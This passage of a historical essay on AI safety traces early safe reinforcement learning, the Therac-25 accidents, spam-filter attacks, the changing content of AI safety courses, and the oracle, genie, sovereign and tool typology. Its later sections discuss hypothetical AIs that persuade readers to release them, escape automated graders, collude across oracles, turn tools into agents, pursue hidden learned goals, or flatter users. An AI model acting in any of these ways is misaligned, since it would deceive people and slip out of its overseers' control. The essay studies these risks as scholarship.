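| Long route | 8 | 0.5% | 7.96 | 0 |
| Stay at depot | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. By that standard the robot stays at the depot. Tosatto (2018), in the lecture *Risk Aware RL*, gives Heger's learning rule in terms of rewards:

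*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← min{ *Q*(*s*, *a*), *r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) }

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each try, the agent calculates a new estimate from the reward *r* and the best it can expect from the next state *s*′, then keeps the lower of the old and new estimates. A single bad result, however rare, therefore lowers the estimate permanently. The robot that never leaves the depot is an example of why *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

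Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki let the designer decide how much risk to accept. They had in mind processes like a chemical plant, where the reward is the yield and it seems wrong to enter an explosion that might kill people in the same account. As Geibel and Wysotzki explain in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), the designer marks some states as error states, and the risk of a policy is the probability of ever entering one:

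ρ<sup>π</sup>(*x*) = P(the agent reaches an error state | it starts from *x*)

The agent then has to maximise *V*<sup>π</sup> while keeping ρ<sup>π</sup>(*x*) ≤ ω, where ω is a limit the designer sets. With ω at 1 per cent, the delivery robot takes the long route.

The algorithm finds such a policy by maximising ξ*V*<sup>π</sup> − ρ<sup>π</sup>. It starts with ξ = 0, which minimises risk and ignores reward, and raises ξ step by step until the risk from some state exceeds ω. Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and another was in the far corner, and about a fifth of the time the agent moved in a direction it had not chosen. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the limit of 13 per cent from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within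 the limit from all 25 safe squares and still averaged 0.442, partly by walking to the more distant goal. The algorithm ended with a policy between the two.

If reward and risk are discounted alike, this procedure has the same effect as penalizing the agent by 1/ξ for each error. Accidents still carry a numerical penalty, but the algorithm finds it after the designer chooses a probability, which is easier to defend in public.

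The method makes training too dangerous to do on a real road, though it is tolerable in a simulator. According to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), the agent has to enter error states repeatedly, such as car collisions or helicopter crashes, before it can estimate the risk.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto avoided this by restricting what the agent could do. They used a Lyapunov function, borrowed from control engineering, which gives a number *L*(*s*) for how far a system is from where it should be. They proved in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002) that if *L* is positive outside a target region, and every permitted action either enters the region or lowers *L* by at least Δ, then the system gets there within ⌈*L*(*s*)/Δ⌉ steps (the brackets mean rounding up). If *L* starts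 at 10 and each action lowers it by at least 2, five steps are enough. The guarantee holds whether the agent is well trained, untrained or choosing at random.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. One learner could choose only between two controllers that always add energy. It got the pendulum upright in every trial, averaging 25.4 seconds over its first ten test trials. The learner with the least built-in knowledge failed in about half of its first ten tests, even with 900 seconds for each.

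After 20,000 trials, though, the unrestricted learner was faster, at 18.7 seconds against 21.0. It had learned to push against the swing, which briefly loses energy but turns the pendulum round sooner and saves time overall. The constraint that guaranteed success also ruled out this best solution. Perkins and Barto reported this drawback but thought the guarantees would usually be worth it.

Their introduction cites both Weld and Etzioni and Gordon, so the influence within this group of researchers is documented. Machine-learning researchers continued to use the idea. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applied Lyapunov functions to agents that must respect limits of the kind Geibel and Wysotzki had set.

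### Radiation, aircraft and spam

Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, and cited a 1986 survey by Nancy Leveson. Her best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. One fault could leave the machine set up for the wrong beam if the operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough. An earlier model had similar software faults, but hardware locks kept them from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left these locks out of the Therac-25.

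Leveson concluded that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the company that handles complaints. She also distinguished safety from reliability. Software can meet its specification every time and still kill people if the specification is wrong. Alignment courses teach something similar about objectives, although she was writing about programs with no goals of their own.

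Aviation engineers faced Gordon's problem in piloted aircraft. NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks in its controls, hoping that the software could adapt if the aircraft was damaged. Regulators normally certify a fixed program that engineers have already tested, but a network that learns in flight changes after testing. Engineers tried to address this with stability proofs, limits on how far the network could alter a command, and monitors that estimated during flight how much to trust its output.

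Spam filters faced deliberate opponents. A simple filter gives each word a score, positive if it is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail, and blocks a message whose total is above zero. If the sales pitch scores 5, a spammer can add six innocent words worth −1 each and get through. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied the added-word attack in 2005. A year later Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted such attacks into types, including those that corrupt the data a system learns from. Amodei and colleagues cite a later paper by Barreno's group, but list it under security, as a neighbouring subject.

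### Two communities

*Concrete Problems* acknowledges a sizable earlier literature on safe exploration, but its references leave out Heger, Gordon, Perkins and Barto, Geibel and Wysotzki, Fox and Das, and Leveson. It does cite a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, which covers both methods that change what the agent optimises, such as Heger's, and methods that change how it explores. Citing a survey is ordinary practice, and a curious student could follow that citation to the survey and from there to Heger. An introduction that repeats only the five problems leaves out the citation.

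Ignorance, too, is only part of the explanation. In 2014 Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, published interviews on its website with Fox and Gordon, who by then used the name Diana Spears. So at least one person at the centre of the field had looked for this work and found it years before most of the present courses existed.

Francis Rhys Ward compared safety engineers with the newer "AI safety/longtermist" community in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). He wrote that safety engineers set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them, while the newer community studied the goals of much more capable machines. He thought each could learn from the other, which suggests that in 2020 they were not yet doing so enough. This is one researcher's impression, but Ward had worked in safety engineering and was moving to research on how AI can learn human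 values.

Hendrycks's textbook is a clear exception. Its chapter on safety engineering places AI alongside aircraft and nuclear power plants, and teaches principles of safe design and the management of rare, very damaging events. The reading list recommends Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Students of this book will not think that safety began with AI. But the list omits Weld and Etzioni, Gordon and the early work on safe reinforcement learning, so the book presents engineering as an older discipline with lessons for AI and leaves out the AI researchers who had already tried to apply such lessons.

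Authors who omit this work can reply that it concerned weaker systems and a different problem. It did concern weaker systems. Weld and Etzioni's method needed a complete description of the world, Gordon's needed a plan small enough to search, and Perkins and Barto's needed a system whose physics they understood. Nobody has any of these for a large language model working on the open internet. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about the verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, noting that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. None of the early methods dealt with a machine that hides its aims, so a course on preventing an AI takeover can reasonably leave them out.

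The second part holds only for such a course. Weld and Etzioni wanted to stop machines from "causing us harm in the process of obeying our orders", which is almost how a lecturer would describe the problem of side effects today. Their softbot is also less dated than their planner, now that people let language-model agents run commands on their own computers. A method's weakness is a reason not to teach it, but doesn't change who saw the problem first. Historians of the field quote Wiener and Good even though they had no method.

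## Which early ideas are still taught, and which have gone?

Five ideas recur in writing on AI risk from the 2000s and early 2010s. One is boxing, which means running a dangerous AI in isolation. Another sorts advanced AIs into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The complexity of value is the claim that no short rule captures what people care about. The last is the argument about wishes, in which a machine ruins someone by doing what they asked, even though it may know what they meant.

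A comparison of ten teaching texts from 2022 to 2026 found none of the five ideas under its original name in required material. Eight of the ten still include the argument about wishes, usually as "specification gaming". Three teach AI control, which may be a successor to boxing. CEV and the four types have almost disappeared.

### Ten texts

One online course has left the longest record. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, in a version archived around the end of 2022, has seven weeks of readings followed by a project. Each week takes about two hours of preparation and an hour and a half of discussion. A facilitator's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) lists the readings of the next version. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety, has since replaced that version twice. Its later alignment course was current in 2025, and its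 *Technical AI Safety* was on its website in November 2026.

Five more texts come from universities. The University of Toronto (2024) taught alignment to computer science students in winter 2024. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) and Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) followed, then UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026). *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is a reading group run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student organisation. The tenth text is Hendrycks's textbook.

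The comparison uses the titles of readings, units and classes, and the courses' own notes on them. "Required" means a course puts the idea on its main reading list, among its main topics or in the title of a class. "Absent" appears only where the full reading list was compared. A dash means the idea is missing from the titles or description in the second column, which is much weaker evidence that the course omits it.

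| Text and version | Compared | Boxing | Four types | CEV | Complexity of value | Wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, late 2022 | All readings | Absent | Absent | Inside an optional essay | Required, loosely, as goal inference | Required, as specification gaming |
| *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* | All readings | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required, loosely, as goal inference | Required, as specification gaming |
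| BlueDot Impact, alignment, 2025 | Unit titles, readings of three units | Required, as AI control | – | – | Optional, loosely, as goal inference | Optional, as specification gaming |
| BlueDot Impact, technical safety, November 2026 | Topics, some readings of two units | Required, as AI control | – | – | – | Required, as specification gaming |
| MAIA, 2026 | Topics, readings of two weeks | Required, as AI control | – | – | – | Required, as specification gaming |
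| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Class titles, readings of four classes | – | – | – | – | Required, as reward hacking |
| University of Toronto, winter 2024 | Course description | – | – | – | – | – |
| UMass, spring 2026 | Class titles | – | – | – | – | Required, as reward hacking |
| Princeton University, spring 2025 | All suggested readings | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional, as specification gaming |
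| Hendrycks, 2025 | Section headings | – | – | – | – | – |

The ten texts are a small sample chosen by hand, and their choices of what to teach were not all independent. MIT's reading group assigns BlueDot's own introduction to scalable oversight as a core reading. Copying is common outside the table too. TAISI, a student fellowship in Toronto, calls its curriculum "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. The anonymous *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) shares many readings with Ngo's course. It also refers students to a "Learn More" section at the end of the document, which Ngo's curriculum has and this one lacks. If Ngo left an idea out in 2022, it may be missing from several later courses because nobody there considered it.

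A topic can also come up in class without being on the reading list. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the main paper on AI control, gave a guest lecture at Harvard in the session on scheming and deception. He may well have talked about control, although neither the session's title nor its readings mention it. Few students would find CEV in Ngo's 2022 course. It comes up in a further reading for week three, Yudkowsky's essay "AGI ruin", which contrasts an AI built to carry out CEV with one that lets people correct it. BlueDot Impact made the essay a main reading in Alignment 201, its more advanced course, so some students there have at least seen the term.

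Matching titles can also produce false positives. Princeton has a week called "Monitoring and Control", but its readings include none of the papers on AI control. Several concern control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a robot or vehicle inside a set of safe states. These are modern relatives of the Lyapunov functions that Perkins and Barto used in 2002.

The column on the complexity of value depends most on judgment. The reading behind "goal inference" is Paul Christiano's essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He argues that even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, working out what they want would still be difficult, because people make mistakes. This is close to the claim that nobody can write human values down in a short rule, but it concerns how to learn values more than how many parts they have, so a stricter reader could mark the whole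 column absent.

### One chapter of Bostrom

Ngo assigned only chapter seven of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which covers instrumental convergence. Most of the early ideas come later in the book. Chapter eight discusses machines that satisfy a goal in unintended ways, chapter nine covers boxing, chapter ten compares oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and chapter thirteen explains CEV.

The *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a facilitator who had evidently gone further than the assignment, mentions that Bostrom explores several boxing methods "that aren't all that promising", but doesn't explain why. A participant who relied on this summary would learn that boxing had been proposed and that it was weak, but would have no argument to judge.

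Ngo's course still raised the question behind CEV, as a discussion prompt. Christiano had defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Ngo asked students whether "what the human wants" meant what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection. The third option resembles CEV for a single person. Ngo's next prompt asked how to define alignment with a group. Students could reach the problem CEV was meant to solve without hearing that anyone had proposed a solution.

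University courses now address the problem of groups in other ways. Toronto's course planned to combine language models with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Princeton's course raises the question "Whose values?" and suggests work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to accommodate people who disagree. Neither course mentions CEV in the material compared, and both start from people's current preferences rather than the ones they would have after reflection, as CEV would. Hendrycks has a long chapter on law, fairness, wellbeing, preferences and moral uncertainty. Its headings include much of the subject matter once taught under CEV and the complexity of value, but they don't show whether he discusses either idea.

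### From AGI Safety Fundamentals to Technical AI Safety

An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early syllabus of AGI Safety Fundamentals, reflects an earlier version of the course than the one Ngo archived. Its newest readings are from about 2021. The optional readings include "Gwern on tool AI", an essay arguing that AIs built as tools would tend to be replaced by AIs that act on their own. It is the only reading in any of these lists that deals directly with one of the four types. It was gone by the end of 2022, and Ngo's archived curriculum gives no reason.

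Specification gaming has moved in and out of the core readings. It was optional in the early list, core in 2022 and 2023, and optional again in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* in the 2025 course. In the latest version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* has a new main reading on it, "Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You", followed by an article on reward hacking in recent frontier models. Earlier versions of the course had no examples from the most advanced systems.

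AI control arrived later. BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (June 2024) go straight from scalable oversight to mechanistic interpretability. The 2025 course adds a unit between the two, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* assigns as a main reading the paper by Shlegeris and his colleagues on how to stay safe even if a model is trying to subvert the precautions. BlueDot also renamed the second unit, from "What is AI safety?" in the 2024 plans to "What is AI alignment?" in the later course. The course that replaced them both has "safety" in its title again, so the swapping of the two words that Krueger described also occurs within BlueDot's own syllabus.

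Agent foundations, a research programme pursued mainly at MIRI, is the clearest example of an idea that is no longer taught. It looks for mathematical theories of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. The early reading list required an introduction to this work called "Embedded agents". In late 2022 agent foundations shared week seven with AI governance and career advice. Everyone read the introduction and then chose one of three further articles.

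In early 2023, governance became the default topic for week seven, with agent foundations as the alternative. One facilitator preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, the archived web version, makes agent foundations a separate eighth unit. The 2025 course has no such unit, and agent foundations is not among the main topics of the latest course. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* keeps it as one track of Alignment 201.

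Ngo did give students a reason for doubt in this case. He wrote in his 2022 notes that agent foundations is less closely connected to existing systems than the research in earlier weeks, and that people disagree about its relevance to deep learning. A student could repeat this objection but would not learn from the course who was right.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* from 2023 also included a paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on avoiding side effects. *Concrete Problems* had listed side effects first among its five problems, with no special connection to theories of embedded agents. The course included the paper only in this unit, which later disappeared, so a student of the 2025 version could easily miss a problem that Weld and Etzioni had worked on in 1994.

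By contrast, roughly the first half of Toronto's course in early 2024 covered idealised models of powerful AI, including perfect planners and universal induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from experience. This theoretical subject had become an alternative in another course a year earlier. The Toronto instructor argued that researchers can make precise statements about such models and then check which conclusions still hold when the assumptions change. He also pointed out that much of the field had developed outside universities, and that its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. He planned to use research papers where possible and to lecture on topics nobody had yet organised for AI researchers.

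BlueDot has not hidden these changes. The 2022 document has a notice that it is obsolete and remains online only for reference, and the 2023 page has one directing newcomers to the newer course. Few newcomers have reason to compare the versions, since both notices send them elsewhere.

### How old are the readings?

Ngo listed 37 core readings for the seven main weeks of his 2022 course, counting every alternative. Twenty-three were from 2020 or later, and only two were from before 2015. The older was a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and the other was Bostrom's chapter.

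The assigned readings have since become more recent. In MAIA's *Week 2*, on outer alignment (the gap between what we want and what we train a system to do), the four core readings date from 2020 to 2024, and the oldest recommended one is from 2017. In MAIA's *Week 5*, on control and oversight, the core readings are all from 2024 or 2025, and the oldest recommended one is from 2016. Five compulsory papers for Harvard's class on training language models date from 2022 to 2025. None of these readings dates from the years when people first proposed boxing or CEV, though a recent article can retell an old argument.

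Two papers from 2018 are already losing their place among the core readings, though their ideas are still taught. In AI safety via debate, two models argue and a person judges. Iterated amplification builds a stronger overseer by breaking hard tasks into easier ones. Both papers were core readings in 2022, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* still assigned them in 2025. At MIT in 2026 they are "further" readings, while BlueDot's introduction to the subject is a core one. Students can now learn the ideas from a digest without reading the original papers. Kuhn observed the same change in physics, and here it has taken eight years. Ngo had already moved in this direction by assigning blog posts in place of several technical papers.

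Some courses still assign original texts rather than rely on digests. Princeton's students debate new research papers in teams of critics and supporters, and the audience scores each paper before and after the debate. Students at UMass must explain how each reading differs from earlier work. According to the notes by Chooi, Siwek and Wang, Harvard's first-week readings contrast the view that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon improves itself beyond human ability. Kuhn associated this kind of teaching with philosophy and the social sciences. But the rival positions are nearly all recent, so students learn to judge current disagreements and see little of how earlier ones ended.

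### Four editions of one textbook

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* covers AI as a whole, and its editions show how the treatment of risk changed over 25 years. The 1995 edition raised the subject in a short section near the end called "What If We Do Succeed?" Toronto's course description opens with almost the same question.

The second edition (2003) added a section on the ethics and risks of AI. It quoted Good on the ultraintelligent machine and Vinge on the singularity, and discussed Asimov's laws. It also listed more ordinary worries, such as people losing their jobs, their privacy and their sense of being unique.

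The third edition, published in December 2009, added Yudkowsky and Omohundro to the list of names. Russell and Norvig reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They also gave their own version of the argument about wishes, in which a robot told to minimise human suffering might conclude that the best plan is to end the human race, since people will always find some way to suffer. Students in general AI courses could read this argument in their textbook years before the first alignment courses.

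The fourth edition (2020) moved the problem to the first chapter, under the name "value alignment problem". It proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want and has to learn it from them, an approach Russell and his colleagues had developed in their own research. Sections on weapons, surveillance, fairness, trust, work, robot rights and safety replaced the old list of worries, and the fear of no longer feeling unique lost its separate heading.

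In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig acknowledge the break. They write that earlier editions assumed that human designers supplied the objective, and that the new edition no longer assumes the system knows it. Most of the algorithms in the book still take the objective as given, so the definition of the field has changed more than its methods. Even so, readers learn in the opening pages that Russell and Norvig used to define AI differently, which Kuhn did not expect textbook writers to admit.

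## What became of the oracle, genie, sovereign and tool?

The four types of AI that courses now leave out were answers to the question of how much people should let a very capable machine do. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the most cautious answer, the oracle, which they defined as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Two years later, in chapter ten of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the oracle with the genie, the sovereign and the tool.

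*Superintelligence 15*, which Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-term. A tool is a system that is not designed to pursue goals.

### Four ways to look for a cure

Suppose a hospital wants a cure for a disease.

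| Type | What it would do | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Describe a drug and how to make it | The description may be wrong, impossible to check, or chosen for its effect on the reader |
| Genie | Run the laboratory, produce the drug, then stop | It may follow the words of the command and miss the intention |
| Sovereign | Work against disease for years, choosing its own projects | An error in its aim affects everything it does, and nobody reviews each step |
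| Tool | Score thousands of compounds and display the best, with predicted side effects | The display may omit something important, or doctors may stop checking it |

An oracle and a tool could produce the same output, but Bostrom allowed an oracle to be an agent with goals of its own, limited to answering questions, while a tool has no goals by definition. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is also small, since a genie might take thirty years to carry out a single command such as "cure this disease".

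A genie could describe its plan before acting, but Grace doubted this would help much. Suppose the genie plans to make a drug that would leave patients infertile. If it knows that patients would hate this, it will probably choose another drug. If it has no idea that they would care, it may leave infertility out of a short description. The preview helps only if the genie knows about the effect and is unsure whether people would mind. A genie also needs access to the world to do its work, so Bostrom thought that anyone planning to confine one securely might do better to ask an oracle for a blueprint.

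He did not conclude that the oracle was clearly the safest type. Each type can do much of what the others do, because people can carry out an oracle's instructions or order a sovereign to wait for commands. Even an oracle that works perfectly will answer whoever controls it, including someone who wants a weapon.

### Could advanced AI work like Google Maps?

The tool joined the list because of a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings, and tricking the driver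 would serve no purpose.

In *Superintelligence 16*, Grace quotes Karnofsky's more exact version of the distinction between tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out *A*. Karnofsky observed that in nearly all existing software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what follows it. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

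Yudkowsky had already argued that even an oracle needs goals, because a machine that only answers questions still has to decide which facts to look for and how to think about them. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he applied a similar argument to both of Karnofsky's steps.

He began with the calculation, arguing that no program can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so a tool that outdoes people has to find clever ways to search. It took researchers about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could beat humanity at such problems would need to do original computer science and write its own programs, so it would be much less like a route planner.

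The summary worried him too. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify the claim by reading the sequence. If designers asked for explanations that people understand, the program would have to choose its words by their effect on the reader.

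Yudkowsky borrowed an example of the danger from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, and he ends his life in despair. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. If the designers score the outcome but not the report's accuracy, the program may tell a useful lie instead.

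Bur's program searches for the report that works best on the patient, whereas Karnofsky had described a program that searches for the best treatment and then reports what it found. Grace illustrates this distinction with paperclips. Suppose a program looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody followed it. It can give a repulsive plan the top score even though the reader will refuse it, so its search doesn't favor plans that sound attractive.

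Karnofsky's proposal therefore withstands Bur's example, but only when the summary is simple, such as a route on a map. A plan for treating a new disease may have thousands of consequences, and some part of the program must select which ones to mention. Armstrong pointed out that a summary might leave out the one drawback that mattered to people. If designers train the program to write summaries that readers approve of, they face Bur's problem again.

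Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be the best design, but he denied that it was the obvious one, since McCarthy, Good, Minsky and Vinge had all thought about advanced AI without proposing it. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking anyone, and he argued that people overlook such programs even though they far outnumber the ones that offer advice.

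### Can a powerful search stay harmless?

Bostrom added the tool to his typology, but he thought a powerful one could become dangerous in the same ways as an agent. Simple software does roughly what its programmer had in mind, but more capable software is useful because it finds solutions the programmer had not thought of, and some of those may be harmful. He mentions an automated search for the design of an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search came up with what was in effect a radio receiver, which picked up the signals of nearby computers.

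He also worried that a program searching for the solution to a very hard problem might need to plan its search. Like an agent's plan, this plan could include getting more computing power or preventing interruptions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) later described a version of this problem for machine learning. Training is a search through possible programs, and it may find one that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal the developers used to score it.

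The readers in Grace's group were divided. One argued that tools are transparent and therefore safer, because anyone can pause a conventional problem-solving program and predict its next steps. That reader made an exception for neural networks, and nearly all of today's capable systems are neural networks. Another objected that if every search has a goal and every goal is dangerous, then Google Maps is dangerous too. This is a fair limit on Bostrom's argument, because a route planner searches only roads, and nothing outside the map affects a route's score. The danger grows as designers let the search cover more of the world, including the people who will read the result.

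Asked to prevent human suffering, the tool in *Tools versus agents* lists two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and its user can reject the first. *Tools want to become agents* describes a less obviously dangerous plan, which could tempt even a user who reads every plan carefully. A good plan makes efficient use of the user's resources, and the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The tool might propose this without saying so, for example by recommending a piece of software to manage the project.

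### Would people keep using tools?

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen granted that tools might be safer than agents but argued that people would replace them anyway. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a job needs, making everything else instantaneous can speed up the job by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed by speeding up everything else, while a rival without staff in the loop has no such limit. People may also stop being useful for checking a computer's decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly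 losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

Users also want results more than advice. A driver uses a map to get somewhere, and would often rather have a car that drives itself. Gwern expected laws and the fear of disaster to slow the shift from tools to agents without removing the pressure for it.

Gwern's technical reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that moves patients towards the more promising treatments as results arrive can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. A learning program gains similarly if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so do whatever the tool does. He notes that this requires the agent to have enough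 data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. In the technical argument, Gwern counts almost any choice as agency, including a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine. Karnofsky could accept all of those choices in a tool, because he was worried about systems that carry out plans in the world, and a program can be very selective about its data without doing that.

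### An answer that nobody reads

Work on oracles continued, mostly in technical papers. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions can succeed by predicting the world accurately or by influencing its readers so that the world comes to match the prediction. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a design that removes the second option.

The "counterfactual oracle" is designed for a worst case in which the machine is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward.

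1. The oracle writes its answer, *o*, to a question about some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people will see it. The operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

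The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The score *S* can be −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. On average this score is highest when *o* equals E[*F* | erasure], the value to be expected if nobody reads the answer. An answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already fixed at zero.

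Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 invented companies. Suppose a company would earn 6 if the oracle published nothing. Publishing a forecast changes investors' behaviour, so the actual profit becomes 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An ordinary oracle, scored on its published forecasts, would do best by forecasting 10.5, because publishing that forecast raises the profit from 6 to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

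In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts and stayed above zero when people did, because the design forecasts a world in which the forecast has no effect. Sometimes people want such a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future dangers hopes people will act on the warning and make it false. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so the operators never have to throw away a real answer.

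*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result using diagrams of which events affect which. In an ordinary oracle, the answer affects the state of the world, which affects the reward. In the counterfactual design, the actual state of the world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world.

For the hospital, the restrictions are severe. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if the doctors also test the treatment when the answer is erased before they see it. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might take into account the second one's answer and its effects on readers. Asking which new drug to make is harder still, because grading the answer requires making the drug, which means the answer has affected the world.

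Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that the operators believe are safe. If every five-bit message is harmless, the oracle can choose from 32 answers. Two such oracles could together choose from 1,024 combinations, but if neither gets its reward before the other one answers, they might cooperate to produce a dangerous combined message.

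Critics in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* thought the difficulty had moved elsewhere. The automatic grader has to withstand a superintelligence, with nobody looking at the answers it grades. The oracle must also care only about the present question, since it might still try to escape if it cared about later copies of itself. And if erasures are rare, the oracle learns slowly and could produce a harmful message by accident while it is still guessing. A defender replied that a random string of text is very unlikely to persuade anyone. This is a good answer to the last point, but the first two remain. The proof covers the oracle's incentive and assumes that the equipment is secure.

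Useful questions were scarce as well. In 2019, a post called *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle of either design. The same year, in *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell advised building an oracle if superintelligence were near.

### Where do language models fit?

A chatbot looks like an oracle because it answers typed questions with text, but developers usually train chatbots with RLHF, which is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and O'Rourke's method. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only from answers that nobody reads, while RLHF rewards a model for the kind of answers that readers prefer, whether because they are true or because they are flattering. Chatbots tend to flatter their users. The designers of oracles feared a deliberate plot to influence readers, but a model can learn to please readers without any plan.

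Turning a chatbot into an agent takes little more than a program that carries out the commands in its text. Karnofsky was right that the two steps are separable, but the separation is weak protection because any customer can join them again. The same model can act as an oracle when it summarises a medical paper and as a genie when it books a patient's appointments. If its owner leaves it running for weeks with a general instruction to look after the clinic, it begins to resemble a sovereign. Grace had arranged the types by how far a system pursues goals and how much say people keep over it. These two scales suit language models better than the types do, since one model can occupy different places on them depending on how people use it. She had also noticed that the grand word "sovereign" would cover an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision.

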